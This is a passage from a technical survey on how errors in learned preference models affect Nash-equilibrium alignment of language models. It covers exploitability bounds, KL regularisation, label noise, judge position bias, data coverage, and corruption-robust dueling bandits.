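No better guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there are two responses, and the estimate gives response 1 a margin of 0.001 over response 2 when the true margin is −0.049, so the largest error is 0.05. The equilibrium policy under the estimate always gives response 1. Under the true preferences it loses to response 2 by 0.049, which is nearly the full error.

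The number of responses does not appear in the bound, which is convenient for language models. However, ε is the largest error over all pairs of responses, so it can be large even when the preference model is accurate on average. If the model is badly wrong about a few unusual responses and the errors favour them, training will favour them too. The bound does not give the number of comparisons needed to make ε small.

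### The policy itself can change completely

Take the three-response cycle again, with small margins this time. Response 1 beats response 2 by 0.02, response 2 beats response 3 by 0.02, and response 3 beats response 1 by 0.02. The Nash policy gives each response with probability 1/3. By the formula for cycles, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so small changes to one margin have large effects:

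- If the estimate puts the margin of response 2 over response 3 at 0.04, the Nash policy becomes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).
- If the estimate puts it at −0.02, response 3 appears to beat both of the others, and the Nash policy gives nothing else.

In the second case the error is 0.04, so the bound on exploitability is also 0.04. Under the true matrix, the policy loses to response 2 by only 0.02. The policy is good by win rate, although two thirds of its probability has moved.

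As the estimated margin falls from 0.02 towards zero, the Nash policy moves gradually from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) towards (0, 1/2, 1/2). Once the margin is even slightly negative, the policy jumps to (0, 0, 1).

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this problem "fragile consensus" in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. A policy may concentrate on responses whose advantages are too small to distinguish from noise, and a small change in the matrix can reverse which response dominates. The description is accurate, but by the bound above, a reversal caused by errors of at most ε lowers the win rate by at most ε. The developer still loses reproducibility, because two teams that collect separate votes from the same population could release almost unbeatable models that give entirely different answers.

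People often criticise reward models because a small estimation error can change the policy sharply. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) describe two options that each appeal to half the population. A slight error gives one option the higher reward, and a policy that maximises the reward then chooses that option almost every time. They propose the Nash policy as a remedy because it can randomise, and it does so when the preferences form a real cycle. But when two responses are exactly tied, the preference game without regularisation is as sensitive as the reward model. Every mixture of the two responses is a Nash policy, and an estimated margin of 0.001 is enough to select one of them with certainty.

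Small panels show the same effect with larger changes. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) discusses three annotators who rank three responses in the orders 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2, best first. Every majority is two to one, the majorities form a cycle, and the Nash policy is uniform. If the third annotator swaps their top two, response 3 beats both of the others and the Nash policy gives it all the probability.

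### How KL regularisation steadies the policy

With a KL penalty, the policy can no longer jump. The argument below is a derivation for the symmetric preference game. Let π* and π̂ now be the regularised Nash policies of P and P-hat. Each is the best response to itself, which means that

β·log(π*(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π*) + constant,
β·log(π̂(y)/μ(y)) = P-hat(y ≻ π̂) + constant.

We subtract the first line from the second, multiply by the difference d(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y), and sum over all responses. The constants vanish because d sums to zero, and the left side becomes β[KL(π̂, π*) + KL(π*, π̂)].

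The right side splits into two parts. One contains the matrix P-hat with d on both sides, and it is exactly zero, because antisymmetry makes the contributions of each pair cancel. The other is the sum of d(y)·e(y), where

e(y) = P-hat(y ≻ π*) − P(y ≻ π*)

is the error in response y's win rate against the true Nash policy. Since no e(y) exceeds ε in size, this part is at most ε·‖d‖₁, where ‖d‖₁, the L1 distance, is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

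Pinsker's inequality states that each KL divergence is at least ‖d‖₁²/2. Together these facts give β·‖d‖₁² ≤ ε·‖d‖₁, and so

‖π̂ − π*‖₁ ≤ ε/β.

The bound relies on strong monotonicity, which means that moving away from equilibrium creates a restoring force of at least β times the distance. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, proved the same kind of bound for two-player games in general, as a step towards guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset. Their bound limits the two players' combined distance from equilibrium to twice the error divided by β, and in a symmetric game each player accounts for half of that distance. They also point out that only errors against the true Nash policy matter. If that policy rarely gives either of two poor responses, a mistake about which is better has almost no effect.

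For the cycle with margins of 0.02 and a uniform reference policy, the correct regularised policy is uniform at every β. The table gives the policy when the estimate reverses the margin between responses 2 and 3. This reversal changes the margin by 0.04, and the true Nash policy gives each response probability 1/3, so the largest e(y) is 0.04/3, or about 0.0133.

| β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | L1 distance from the correct policy | Bound, 0.0133/β |
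|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.791 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.291 | 0.380 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

At β = 0.1 the policy loses by at most 0.001 under the true matrix, compared with 0.02 without regularisation. This example favours regularisation because the reference policy happens to be the right answer. A large β would hold the trained policy just as strongly to a poor reference policy.

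The bound also helps decide how long to train. A policy within 0.01 nats of its target is within 0.14 of it in L1 distance. If ε = 0.04 and β = 0.1, the target may be 0.4 from the true Nash policy, so the votes needed to get from 0.1 nats to 0.01 would be better used to correct the oracle.

### What regularisation does for the win rate

Regularised games have a second advantage, which is that small errors cost less than ε. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a policy's shortfall against the best response equals β times the KL divergence between the two. Under P-hat, π̂ is the best response to itself. Under P, the best response to π̂ has log-probabilities that differ from those of π̂ by at most ε/β before rescaling, and this limits the divergence to (ε/β)²/2. In the regularised game, the exploitability of π̂ is therefore at most

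ε²/(2β),

which is 0.008 instead of 0.04 in the example with ε = 0.04 and β = 0.1. This simple form is again a derivation. The published theorem has the factor 2/β + 10/β³ in place of 1/(2β), or 10,020 in place of 5 at β = 0.1, because it has to work when the data cover only pairs that involve the true Nash policy.

In the original game, the penalty's own cost of β·KL(π′, μ) comes on top. Against an opponent π′, the true win rate is then at least

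1/2 − β·KL(π′, μ) − ε²/(2β).

The best β for an opponent at distance K is ε/√(2K), and the total loss is then ε·√(2K). This loss exceeds ε, the guarantee without regularisation, for any opponent more than half a nat from the reference policy. Going by these bounds, a developer who cares only about the worst opponent gains nothing from regularisation. It helps by keeping the policy from changing drastically when the estimates change slightly.

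The penalty also limits the damage from large errors on rare responses, since no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Suppose a preference model is badly wrong about a class of strange responses that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples. At β = 0.1, the trained policy produces them at most about once in 45,000 samples, however large the model's errors. At β = 0.01, the factor is e^100, which is too large to offer any protection.

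### The stability theorem of Koriyama and Liang

Koriyama and Liang study the same question but scale the payoff differently. They fix the coefficient of the KL penalty at 1 and instead divide the payoff by the penalty strength β, giving U = (P − 1/2)/β. An entrywise error of ε in P therefore becomes an error of ε/β in U. They measure the difference between policies by total variation, which is half the L1 distance and equals the largest difference in the probability that the policies assign to any set of responses.

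Their theorem bounds the total variation between two equilibria by a constant times the largest difference between the two payoff matrices. The constant depends on how far the payoffs are from an additive form, in which each entry is a term for one response plus a term for the other. A single score per response would produce payoffs of this form, while strong cycles are far from it. In the detailed version, the constant is an unspecified number multiplied by one plus the sixth power of each matrix's distance from the additive form. At β = 0.1, a cycle with the largest possible margins has a distance of 5, which contributes 5⁶ = 15,625 to that sum.

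For preference games, a bound does not need to depend strongly on cycles. Under the ε/β bound, the total variation in these units is at most half the error in U for every preference matrix. Koriyama and Liang mention two simpler bounds of their own, one with a square root and one that applies when at least one of the distances from additive form is below 1. For the reversed cycle at β = 0.1, the square-root bound gives 0.63, the other gives 0.21, and the ε/β bound gives 0.20, while the true value is 0.046. Their theorem also covers the Markov-chain method that the paper proposes and payoffs that are not antisymmetric.

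Their analysis also gives a formula that may be more useful in practice. If the true payoffs are exactly additive, a small antisymmetric error changes the probability of each response y by the fraction e(y)/β, to first order, where e(y) is the amount by which y's win rate against the Nash policy is overestimated. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of one percentage point makes a response about 10% more common. The formula works well even in the weak cycle above, where it predicts changes of 0%, −13% and +13%, compared with actual changes of −1%, −13% and +14%.

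*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to games in which the players also allow for risk. It uses strong monotonicity to prove that the equilibrium of these games depends smoothly on the preference probabilities.

### Labels reversed at a uniform rate

These bounds all assume the worst arrangement of errors. Uniform label flips, which shrink every margin by the factor 1 − 2q, cause far less exploitability than the bounds allow, as the following derivation shows. With q = 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66. That is an error of 0.24, so the general bound permits an exploitability of 0.24 or more.

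The actual figure is zero. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number doesn't change which policies avoid losing, so for any q below 1/2 the Nash policy of the unregularised game stays exactly where it was. In the game by Liu and colleagues it remains (4/11, 4/11, 3/11). At q = 1/2 the answers contain no information. Above 1/2 the game is reversed, and a response that beats all the others now appears to lose to all of them. (A three-response cycle keeps the same Nash policy even then, because reversing every margin produces the same cycle in the other direction.)

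The regularised policy does change. The flips shrink the win-rate part of the payoff and leave the KL penalty alone. Dividing the whole payoff by 1 − 2q shows that the equilibrium is that of the true game with penalty strength

β/(1 − 2q).

A flip rate of 0.1 multiplies the effective β by 1.25, a rate of 0.3 by 2.5 and a rate of 0.45 by 10. The policy stays closer to the reference than the developer intended, and its guarantee becomes weaker. If β = 0.01 and the reference policy gives a response probability e^(−10), a flip rate of 0.3 lowers the policy's guaranteed win rate against that response from 40% to 25%. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this by lowering β by the same factor.

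Experiments that add flips at the same rate for all pairs therefore test a fairly specific kind of noise, which makes the votes less informative and the penalty stronger but doesn't move the equilibrium of the unregularised game.

### Flips whose rate depends on the pair

If some pairs are harder to judge than others, each margin shrinks by its own factor, so no single change to β can describe the result. In a cycle, the Nash policy's probabilities depend on the ratios between margins, so the policy moves even when every majority preference stays the same. In the game by Liu and colleagues, flipping 30% of the answers only in comparisons between responses 2 and 3 reduces their margin from 0.4 to 0.16, and the Nash policy becomes (0.19, 0.47, 0.35). Under the true matrix, response 2 beats this policy 58% of the time.

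Label noise matters less when one response beats all the others. The unregularised Nash policy then depends only on the direction of those majorities, and flips at rates below 1/2 cannot reverse them if flips on a given pair are equally likely in both directions.

Rater errors often favour one kind of response. Suppose an assertive response truly wins 40% of comparisons against an accurate one, but the confident tone sways 30% of the raters who should vote for the accurate response, and no raters err in the other direction. The assertive response then wins 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of the votes. Only 18% of all labels are wrong, yet the majority has reversed, and a Nash policy choosing between the two gives the assertive response every time. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how far the equilibrium moves, and the direction of the errors on close pairs matters more.

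### Oracles that favour the first response shown

Model judges and people may prefer whichever response comes first. Let F(y, y′) be the probability that the oracle picks y when y comes first, and write it as P(y ≻ y′) + b(y, y′), where b is the advantage of the first position. Adding the two orders gives

F(y, y′) + F(y′, y) = 1 + b(y, y′) + b(y′, y),

so antisymmetry fails unless the two advantages cancel.

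Self-play depends on antisymmetry. Swamy and colleagues prove, round by round, that a single policy playing against itself can replace two separate players. Both players start with the same policy, and antisymmetry ensures that they receive the same feedback, so they make the same update and stay identical in the next round. With order bias, the player whose responses come first receives different feedback from the other, and the proof can fail in the first round.

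A constant advantage for the response shown first is harmless in mirror-descent self-play, even without a correction. If the candidate response always comes first, the bias adds the same number to every candidate's win rate, and rescaling the probabilities removes it. The bias is harmful when position is correlated with something else. For example, if a dataset always puts the new model's response first and the old model's second, the bias favours the new model.

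The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average:

½·[F(y, y′) + 1 − F(y′, y)] = P(y ≻ y′) + ½·[b(y, y′) − b(y′, y)].

Choosing the order at random for each query gives the same average and needs only one query. Either way, the result is antisymmetric, so the convergence theorems apply. Its correctness depends on the bias, and a few cases derived from this formula show the range of outcomes.

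Averaging over both presentation orders exactly cancels the advantage of going first if that advantage is the same for both responses in a pair. If the oracle ignores the content with probability s and picks the first response, averaging leaves the true margins multiplied by 1 − s. At s = 0.2, this is equivalent to flipping 10% of labels at random. The unregularised Nash policy doesn't change, but the effective regularisation strength β rises by 25%.

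A constant shift in log-odds is a more natural model for a language-model judge because it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging then shrinks different margins by different amounts. With a shift of 1, a true probability of 0.8 averages to 0.756 and one of 0.9 to 0.864. In the game by Liu and colleagues, the Nash policy changes negligibly, from (0.364, 0.364, 0.273) to (0.370, 0.370, 0.260).

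Averaging over both orders leaves a bias when one response gains more from the first position than the other. Suppose response 1 truly wins 48% of the time against response 2 and gains 10 percentage points from going first, while response 2 gains only 2. The oracle picks response 1 in 58% of cases when it comes first and in 46% when it comes second. The average is 52%, so response 1 appears better. The averaged matrix is antisymmetric, so checking that the two orders sum to one after averaging would not reveal the error. The remaining bias is 0.04, half the difference between the two advantages, and the bounds of ε and ε/β apply to it as to any other bias.

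## Guarantees when the preference model is learned from finite data

When a game is solved with an inaccurate preference matrix, the bounds on exploitability depend on the largest error in any entry. Nobody can measure this error for a language model, because almost every possible pair of responses goes uncompared. Fitting a model to votes gives a weaker guarantee of small average error on pairs like those in the dataset. Whether this guarantee extends to the Nash policy depends on which pairs the dataset contains and whether the model can represent the true preferences.

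### Average error on the training pairs

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, by Ye, Xiong and colleagues, derives sample bounds for the KL-regularised game. It assumes that the developer chooses from a finite class F of antisymmetric candidate preference functions, and that F contains the true P (realisability). Each vote is an independent draw from P. The developer picks the candidate P-hat that makes the observed votes most likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of (P − P-hat)² over all n comparisons is then at most log(|F|/δ).

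With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 votes, the root-mean-square error on the training pairs is at most 0.043. Real networks have far more possible settings. For a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters at 16 bits each, log|F| is about 4.4 billion, and the same accuracy would take 2.4 trillion votes. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such counts imply, so the theorems are more useful for showing how the number of votes needed grows than for predicting the number itself.

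### Moving away from the data

A policy in training does not stay where the votes are. Suppose both responses in every training pair came from the reference policy μ. For another policy π, let W be the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the responses that π produces. If π equals μ, W is 1, and if π keeps only a quarter of what μ would say, W is 4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error of P-hat when π plays π′ is at most

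√(W·W′) × (typical error on the training distribution).

If each player keeps a quarter of the reference responses, a typical error of 0.043 can grow to 0.17. If each keeps a hundredth, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved a similar result for reward models. Only one factor of √W appears in that result, because one of the two responses still comes from μ. The problem is worse in a preference game because both players can move away from the data.

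Optimisation also favours responses whose win rates are overestimated. If the estimated win rates of 1,000 equally good responses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 66%. Training will favour that response even though it is no better than the others.

Policies can also change quickly during training. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the model's answers averaged 162 words before training and 671 after one round. A preference model fitted only to the first batch would have had to judge answers about four times as long as those in its training data. Rosset and colleagues avoided this by collecting new judgments from GPT-4-Turbo in every round.

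Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed dataset on summarisation, with GPT-4o as judge. A model trained with DPO at β = 0.05 won 55.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 38.0% after four. At β = 0.005 it won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. Their alternative, χPO, won 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05 and 51.6% at β = 0.005. It adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (W − 1)/2 and so grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The penalty is meant to keep any response from becoming more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under μ. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11 times, whereas a KL penalty can allow 22,000. The pattern of results fits the inequality, although these runs used Bradley-Terry losses, not a preference game, and repeated passes also cause ordinary overfitting.

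### Why the data must cover the opponent

For a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues use pessimism to guard against unreliable estimates. Their algorithm keeps every candidate preference model that fits the votes nearly as well as P-hat does, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff over all opponents and remaining candidates. If P is among those candidates, the chosen policy's true payoff is at least its worst-case payoff, which is at least that of the true Nash policy. The analysis then only has to control errors in matchups between the Nash policy and its possible opponents.

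The theorem measures these errors with a coverage coefficient κ. For each candidate and each opponent, take the squared difference between the candidate and P-hat in the opponent's matchup with the Nash policy, and divide it by their mean squared difference on the data. κ is the largest such ratio. The exploitability in the regularised game is then at most

√(32·κ·log(|F|/δ)/n).

For the million candidates above, an exploitability of 0.05 requires about 236,000·κ votes.

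It might seem enough for the data to cover the Nash policy's own responses. A small game shows why it isn't. Responses 1 and 2 tie, and the dataset contains only these two, in equal numbers. Response 3 never appears. Two candidates are possible:

- Response 1 beats response 3 in 70% of comparisons, and response 3 always beats response 2.
- Response 2 beats response 3 in 70% of comparisons, and response 3 always beats response 1.

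Always giving response 1 is a Nash policy in the first case, and always giving response 2 is a Nash policy in the second. The dataset contains plenty of both responses, but we can't tell which case is true from votes between them, however many we collect. The best compromise gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and in either case some opponent beats it 58.6% of the time.

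Huang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They construct two games that differ only in their preferences, with a dataset for which the Nash policy is at most twice as likely as μ to give any response. Any algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the two games, however many votes it uses. Their payoffs are 2P − 1, so this corresponds to an exploitability of 1/32. Under Bradley-Terry, by contrast, covering the target policy is enough, because the guarantee compares the trained policy's reward only with the target's. Exploitability compares the trained policy with every opponent, including those that give responses nobody has judged.

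The positive result for general preferences uses an iterative version of χPO. It requires the data to cover a nearly best opponent of the learned policy, which is a weaker condition than covering every opponent. As stated, the theorem requires a number of votes proportional to the square of the coverage limit, although the paper's discussion gives a linear dependence. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies in the run.

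Ye and colleagues conclude that poor coverage probably makes κ extremely large for language models. They cite an RLHF run in which the average ratio between the trained and initial policies' probabilities exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters. This evidence is suggestive, but such ratios only put an upper limit on κ. κ may be much smaller if the candidates differ in a few broad tendencies, such as how much they favour long answers, because votes on ordinary responses can then determine those tendencies for unusual responses too.

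### Choosing which pairs to compare

A developer who can still collect votes can fill the gaps. In each round of the online algorithm by Ye and colleagues, the developer fits P-hat to all votes so far and computes its regularised Nash policy, called the main agent. The developer then picks a second policy, called the enhancer, whose win rate against the main agent is the most uncertain. The algorithm measures this uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any candidate preference model and P-hat on that matchup, relative to their disagreement on earlier pairs. Annotators then compare m pairs of responses, with one response from each policy in every pair.

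The proof relies on a number d, the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a new matchup can be surprising. Each round contributes its squared uncertainty, capped at 1, and the total cannot exceed d. Among 2d rounds there must be one that contributes at most 1/2. The enhancer was the most uncertain opponent in that round, so with enough votes P-hat was accurate for the main agent against every opponent. To reach an exploitability of g in the regularised game, the theorem requires T = 2d rounds with

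m = 18·T·log(2T|F|/δ)/g²

votes in each. For d = 10 and the earlier figures, this comes to about 3.2 million votes per round and 64 million in total. The offline theorem asks for fewer if κ is below about 270. The online theorem also guarantees only that one of the main agents is good, and the developer has to find it with validation data.

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced the enhancer with the best of four responses from the main agent, which favours strong responses over uncertain ones. After three rounds, the model won 78% of comparisons against one trained offline with IPO. The same 8-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels and judged these comparisons. The model also did better on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, with a win rate of 17.7% compared with 9.4% for the IPO model.

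Many practical methods have no second policy and compare only what the current model happens to produce. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which this makes INPO fail. With n samples per round, the duality gap stays above a constant for T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β)).

At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this allows 1.8 billion samples without success. Such failures can arise when one response beats all the others every time but μ gives it with probability e^(−1/(4β)). The regularised Nash policy multiplies the odds of this response by e^(1/(2β)), so it almost always gives that response. At β = 0.01, μ would produce it about once in 72 billion samples.

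The algorithm proposed there, ENPO, also uses an exploring policy but fits no preference model. It looks for responses on which the current policy differs most from some alternative policy, given the pairs collected so far. An extra term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The total regret after T rounds is of order √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. ENPO still needs many votes, since round t uses about t³ of them. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many votes.

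A variant called BENPO lowers the total to order log T/β. The statistical limit on detecting small margins still applies, but in a regularised game the gap scales only with the square of small errors in P-hat, so it can shrink faster than the errors themselves. BENPO requires an explicit preference model, a realisable class and an exact solver for the game.

The exponential lower bound describes a worst case, and the same paper's experiments suggest that ordinary training does better. INPO with β = 0.0025 raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 34.8% to 53.7%. With a step size eight times as large and a smaller β, INPO's win rate fell to 30.2%, while a simplified ENPO reached 58.3%. The simplified ENPO both explores and stabilises the updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. A reward model also supplied the training labels,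 so they couldn't contain preference cycles.

### Win rates from a few samples

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) avoids a fitted preference model by training the policy directly on differences in win rate. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single update. The squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact mirror-descent step is, on average, at most of order

K·R²·log(|Π|/δ)/N,

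where N is the number of training pairs, |Π| the number of candidate policies, R a limit on the log-ratios and K another coverage coefficient. K compares the error on responses from the new policies with the error on the sampled pairs, so it favours sampling close to the current policy. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors to add up over the rounds, but do not prove it.

Their bound assumes exact win rates. The practical algorithm samples five responses per prompt, adds one from GPT-4-Turbo, and estimates each response's win rate from comparisons with the other five. If those comparisons are independent and unbiased, a response with a true win rate of 50% wins at least four of the five 19% of the time. Training only on pairs with a large estimated margin removes many doubtful labels, but it also favours responses that won by chance. In one offline test, training on the 42,000 large-margin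 pairs gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for training on all 63,000. Instead of comparing responses in pairs, the experiments had GPT-4-Turbo score all six on a six-point scale, which guaranteed that the preferences for any one prompt were transitive.

Fresh labels do not correct earlier annotation errors. Rosset and colleagues warn that these errors carry over from one iteration to the next and can be fixed only by going back to the iteration that introduced them.

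Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a learned judge instead, the 0.4-billion-parameter model PairRM. Their algorithm, SPPO, estimates a response's win rate by averaging PairRM's preferences over a few responses from the current policy. It then trains the network towards

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η·(P-hat(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2).

More samples reduce the error from the choice of opponents, but PairRM's own errors remain.

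The 1/2 in this target replaces the constant that would make the new probabilities sum to one. Antisymmetry justifies this approximation, because a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly 1/2, and the resulting error is at most η²/8. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, and the candidate always does, the average rises above 1/2 and the loss pushes up the probability of every sampled response. Exact mirror descent is unaffected by this shift, and DNO cancels it by using differences, but SPPO has to correct the judge's order bias beforehand.

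Even so, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with PairRM reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Wu and colleagues report that iterated DPO and IPO, trained with the same preference model, tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO kept its gains. The effect of errors in the preference model therefore depends partly on the training method.

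### When the class leaves out the true preferences

All of these sample bounds assume some form of realisability, which a Bradley-Terry class violates whenever preferences form a cycle. General preference models are more flexible. Ye and colleagues found that they were more accurate on reasoning questions than reward models trained from the same starting point (80.7% against 74.2% for a small model, 94.8% against 87.8% for a larger one) and about equally accurate elsewhere, but higher accuracy does not establish realisability.

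Methods that train without a preference model make a similar assumption about policies. Iterative χPO requires the policy class to contain the result of every exact update, and ENPO requires the same except very close to equilibrium. This assumption is hard to check for a transformer.

If no candidate is correct, pessimism can give false confidence. In the earlier example, the algorithm keeps only candidates whose summed squared distance from P-hat is at most 18.4. If the true preferences typically differ from P-hat by 0.05, they fall outside this range after about 7,400 votes. The worst case over the remaining candidates is then no longer a safe estimate, and further votes narrow the range around the wrong answer. An exploitability of 0.05 with κ = 1 requires 236,000 votes, and the true preferences are still within the range at that point only if they typically differ from P-hat by less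 than 0.009.

The assumption about the votes can fail even if the other assumptions hold. If annotators share a bias, the guarantees apply to their biased preferences. The theorems also assume that votes are independent. If 40 people supply 100,000 votes, the fitted model approaches the average preference of those 40 people, however large the population they represent.

A weaker guarantee holds without realisability, that is, even if no candidate model is correct. Let e be the typical error of P-hat on the training distribution, whatever its cause, and suppose both players can use only policies with W of at most 3. Under P-hat, the equilibrium of this restricted game wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound above, it therefore wins at least 1/2 − 3e of the time under P, which is 41% for e = 0.03.

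A developer can estimate e by collecting two independent votes, v₁ and v₂, on each of a set of new pairs. The product (v₁ − P-hat)·(v₂ − P-hat) averages to the squared error, because the random parts of the two votes average out. This method detects misfit but not a bias that the annotators share.

A limit of W = 3 is very tight compared with the probability ratios that Ye and colleagues cite. To go beyond it, the developer first has to collect votes on the new policy's responses, refit the model and measure e again.

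## Regret bounds for errors that persist, drift or are chosen by an adversary

The sample bounds for learned preference models assume that every vote is an independent draw from one fixed set of probabilities. This assumption fails if raters share a misconception for a few weeks, if an update changes a model judge halfway through training, or if someone deliberately reverses votes. Developers rarely know enough about such errors to model them. Bandit theory instead assumes a limit on their total size over a run, called the corruption budget, and bounds the damage that the worst errors within that budget can do.

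### Regret in dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two items, sees which one wins a comparison, and uses the result to choose the next pair. Regret measures how much better the best item would have done than the learner's picks, summed over all rounds, including the early ones. If the best item beats the two picks with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the round adds ½·(0.7 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.15. Regret after T rounds is typically of order √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero, which does not happen if regret grows in proportion to T.

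"Best" can mean several things when preferences are not transitive. A Condorcet winner beats every other item more than half the time, but there may be no such item when preferences form a cycle. The Borda winner, which always exists, has the highest average win rate against the other items. The von Neumann winner is the Nash policy. Most bounds for faulty feedback don't use the von Neumann winner, which limits how far they apply to preference games.

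### A deviation budget for several sources

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that improves its policy over K episodes. In each episode it compares one response from its current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, and M sources each cast a vote. The sources may be annotators, reward models or rules of thumb. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's response in episode k with probability pₖ*, and source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. Every source must satisfy

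|p₁ᵐ − p₁*| + |p₂ᵐ − p₂*| + … + |p_Kᵐ − p_K*| ≤ ω.

The errors can differ between sources and depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is the gap between the best achievable win rate against the reference policy and the learner's win rate, summed over episodes.

If the ideal oracle follows a reward that is linear in d known features, and the learner knows how its actions change the environment, the regret is at most of order

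d·(√(K/M) + ω),

up to logarithmic factors. A language model that writes a single response fits this case, because the only effect of each token is to extend the text. In an unknown environment the bound gains another term of order √K, which more sources do not reduce, since M votes on the same episode give no extra information about how the environment behaves.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order max(√(K/M), ω). The ω term arises when one of two responses beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K, the other ties with it, and every source votes at random. These votes are wrong by ω/K when the learner uses the better response and by nothing otherwise, so the total error stays within the budget. The votes don't reveal which response is better, so the learner picks the worse one half the time on average and loses ω/2 over the run. Adding sources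 doesn't help, because every source can have the same error within the budget.

The obvious way to use several sources is to pool their votes, fit a model by least squares, and allow only for random noise in the confidence limits. According to Shi and colleagues, the regret of this method is at least order min(ω√K, K) in at least one case. They recast the problem as a linear bandit with corrupted payoffs, but they take the crucial lower bound from earlier bandit papers and don't construct the hard case, so this result is less secure than the other two.

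Suppose K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, which is an average error of 0.005 per episode. Then √(K/M) is also 50, and the bound is of order 100 if we ignore d, constants and logarithms. On the same basis, the regret of naive pooling is of order 50 × 100 = 5,000, or 0.5 in win rate per episode on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 sources instead of four, √(K/M) falls to 25 while ω stays at 50. These figures compare growth rates and do not predict the result of any particular run.

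A budget of 50 is also very small for an error that persists. A source that is always wrong by 0.05 on the comparisons the learner makes accumulates a total deviation of 500 over 10,000 episodes and 5,000 over 100,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the regret can grow more slowly than K only if the average deviation ω/K goes to zero. Their motivating examples include annotators with different views on verbosity and style, but the average deviation caused by a stable difference in taste would not shrink, so the guarantee is more useful for temporary errors.

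### How weighting limits the damage

The weighting method is easiest to understand with a single source. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that, in each of T rounds, receives a prompt, picks two responses and sees one vote. The reward is again linear. An adversary sees the pair and the true vote, and can reverse up to C votes in total.

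A reversed vote does the most harm when the learner knows little about the comparison. If a thousand earlier votes have already settled how two kinds of response compare, one more vote hardly moves the fitted reward, but it can move it a long way if there are only two. Let u measure this uncertainty. With a single feature, u is roughly one over the square root of the number of earlier votes. The algorithm gives each vote the weight

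w = min(1, u₀/u),

where u₀ is a threshold. A single reversed vote can then shift the estimate by at most u₀, measured on the same scale as the statistical error, and C reversed votes by at most C·u₀. Random noise already causes an error of about √d, so Di and colleagues set u₀ in proportion to √d/C, which keeps the effect of the adversary at a similar size. With d = 4, C = 50 and a link function of slope one, u₀ is 0.04. A vote with uncertainty 0.4 gets a weight of 0.1, and all 50 reversed votes together shift the estimate by at most 2, which equals √d.

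The algorithm sets the weight before it sees the vote, so it does not try to detect which votes are false. Honest votes on unfamiliar comparisons lose weight too, and the slower learning adds regret of order dC. Without the weights, C reversed votes could shift the estimate by an amount of order C. The learner relies on the estimate in every round, so this shift can multiply the usual √T term. The extra ω√K regret from naive pooling arises in the same way. Shi and colleagues use the same weighting principle with a more general measure of uncertainty.

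The regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, and Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Here κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, 1/κ is about 9.5 if reward differences are at most 2 and about 405 if they can reach 6. A second algorithm, designed for Bradley-Terry, removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term. The adversary can still reverse votes on very one-sided pairs, where a small change in probability implies a large change in reward.

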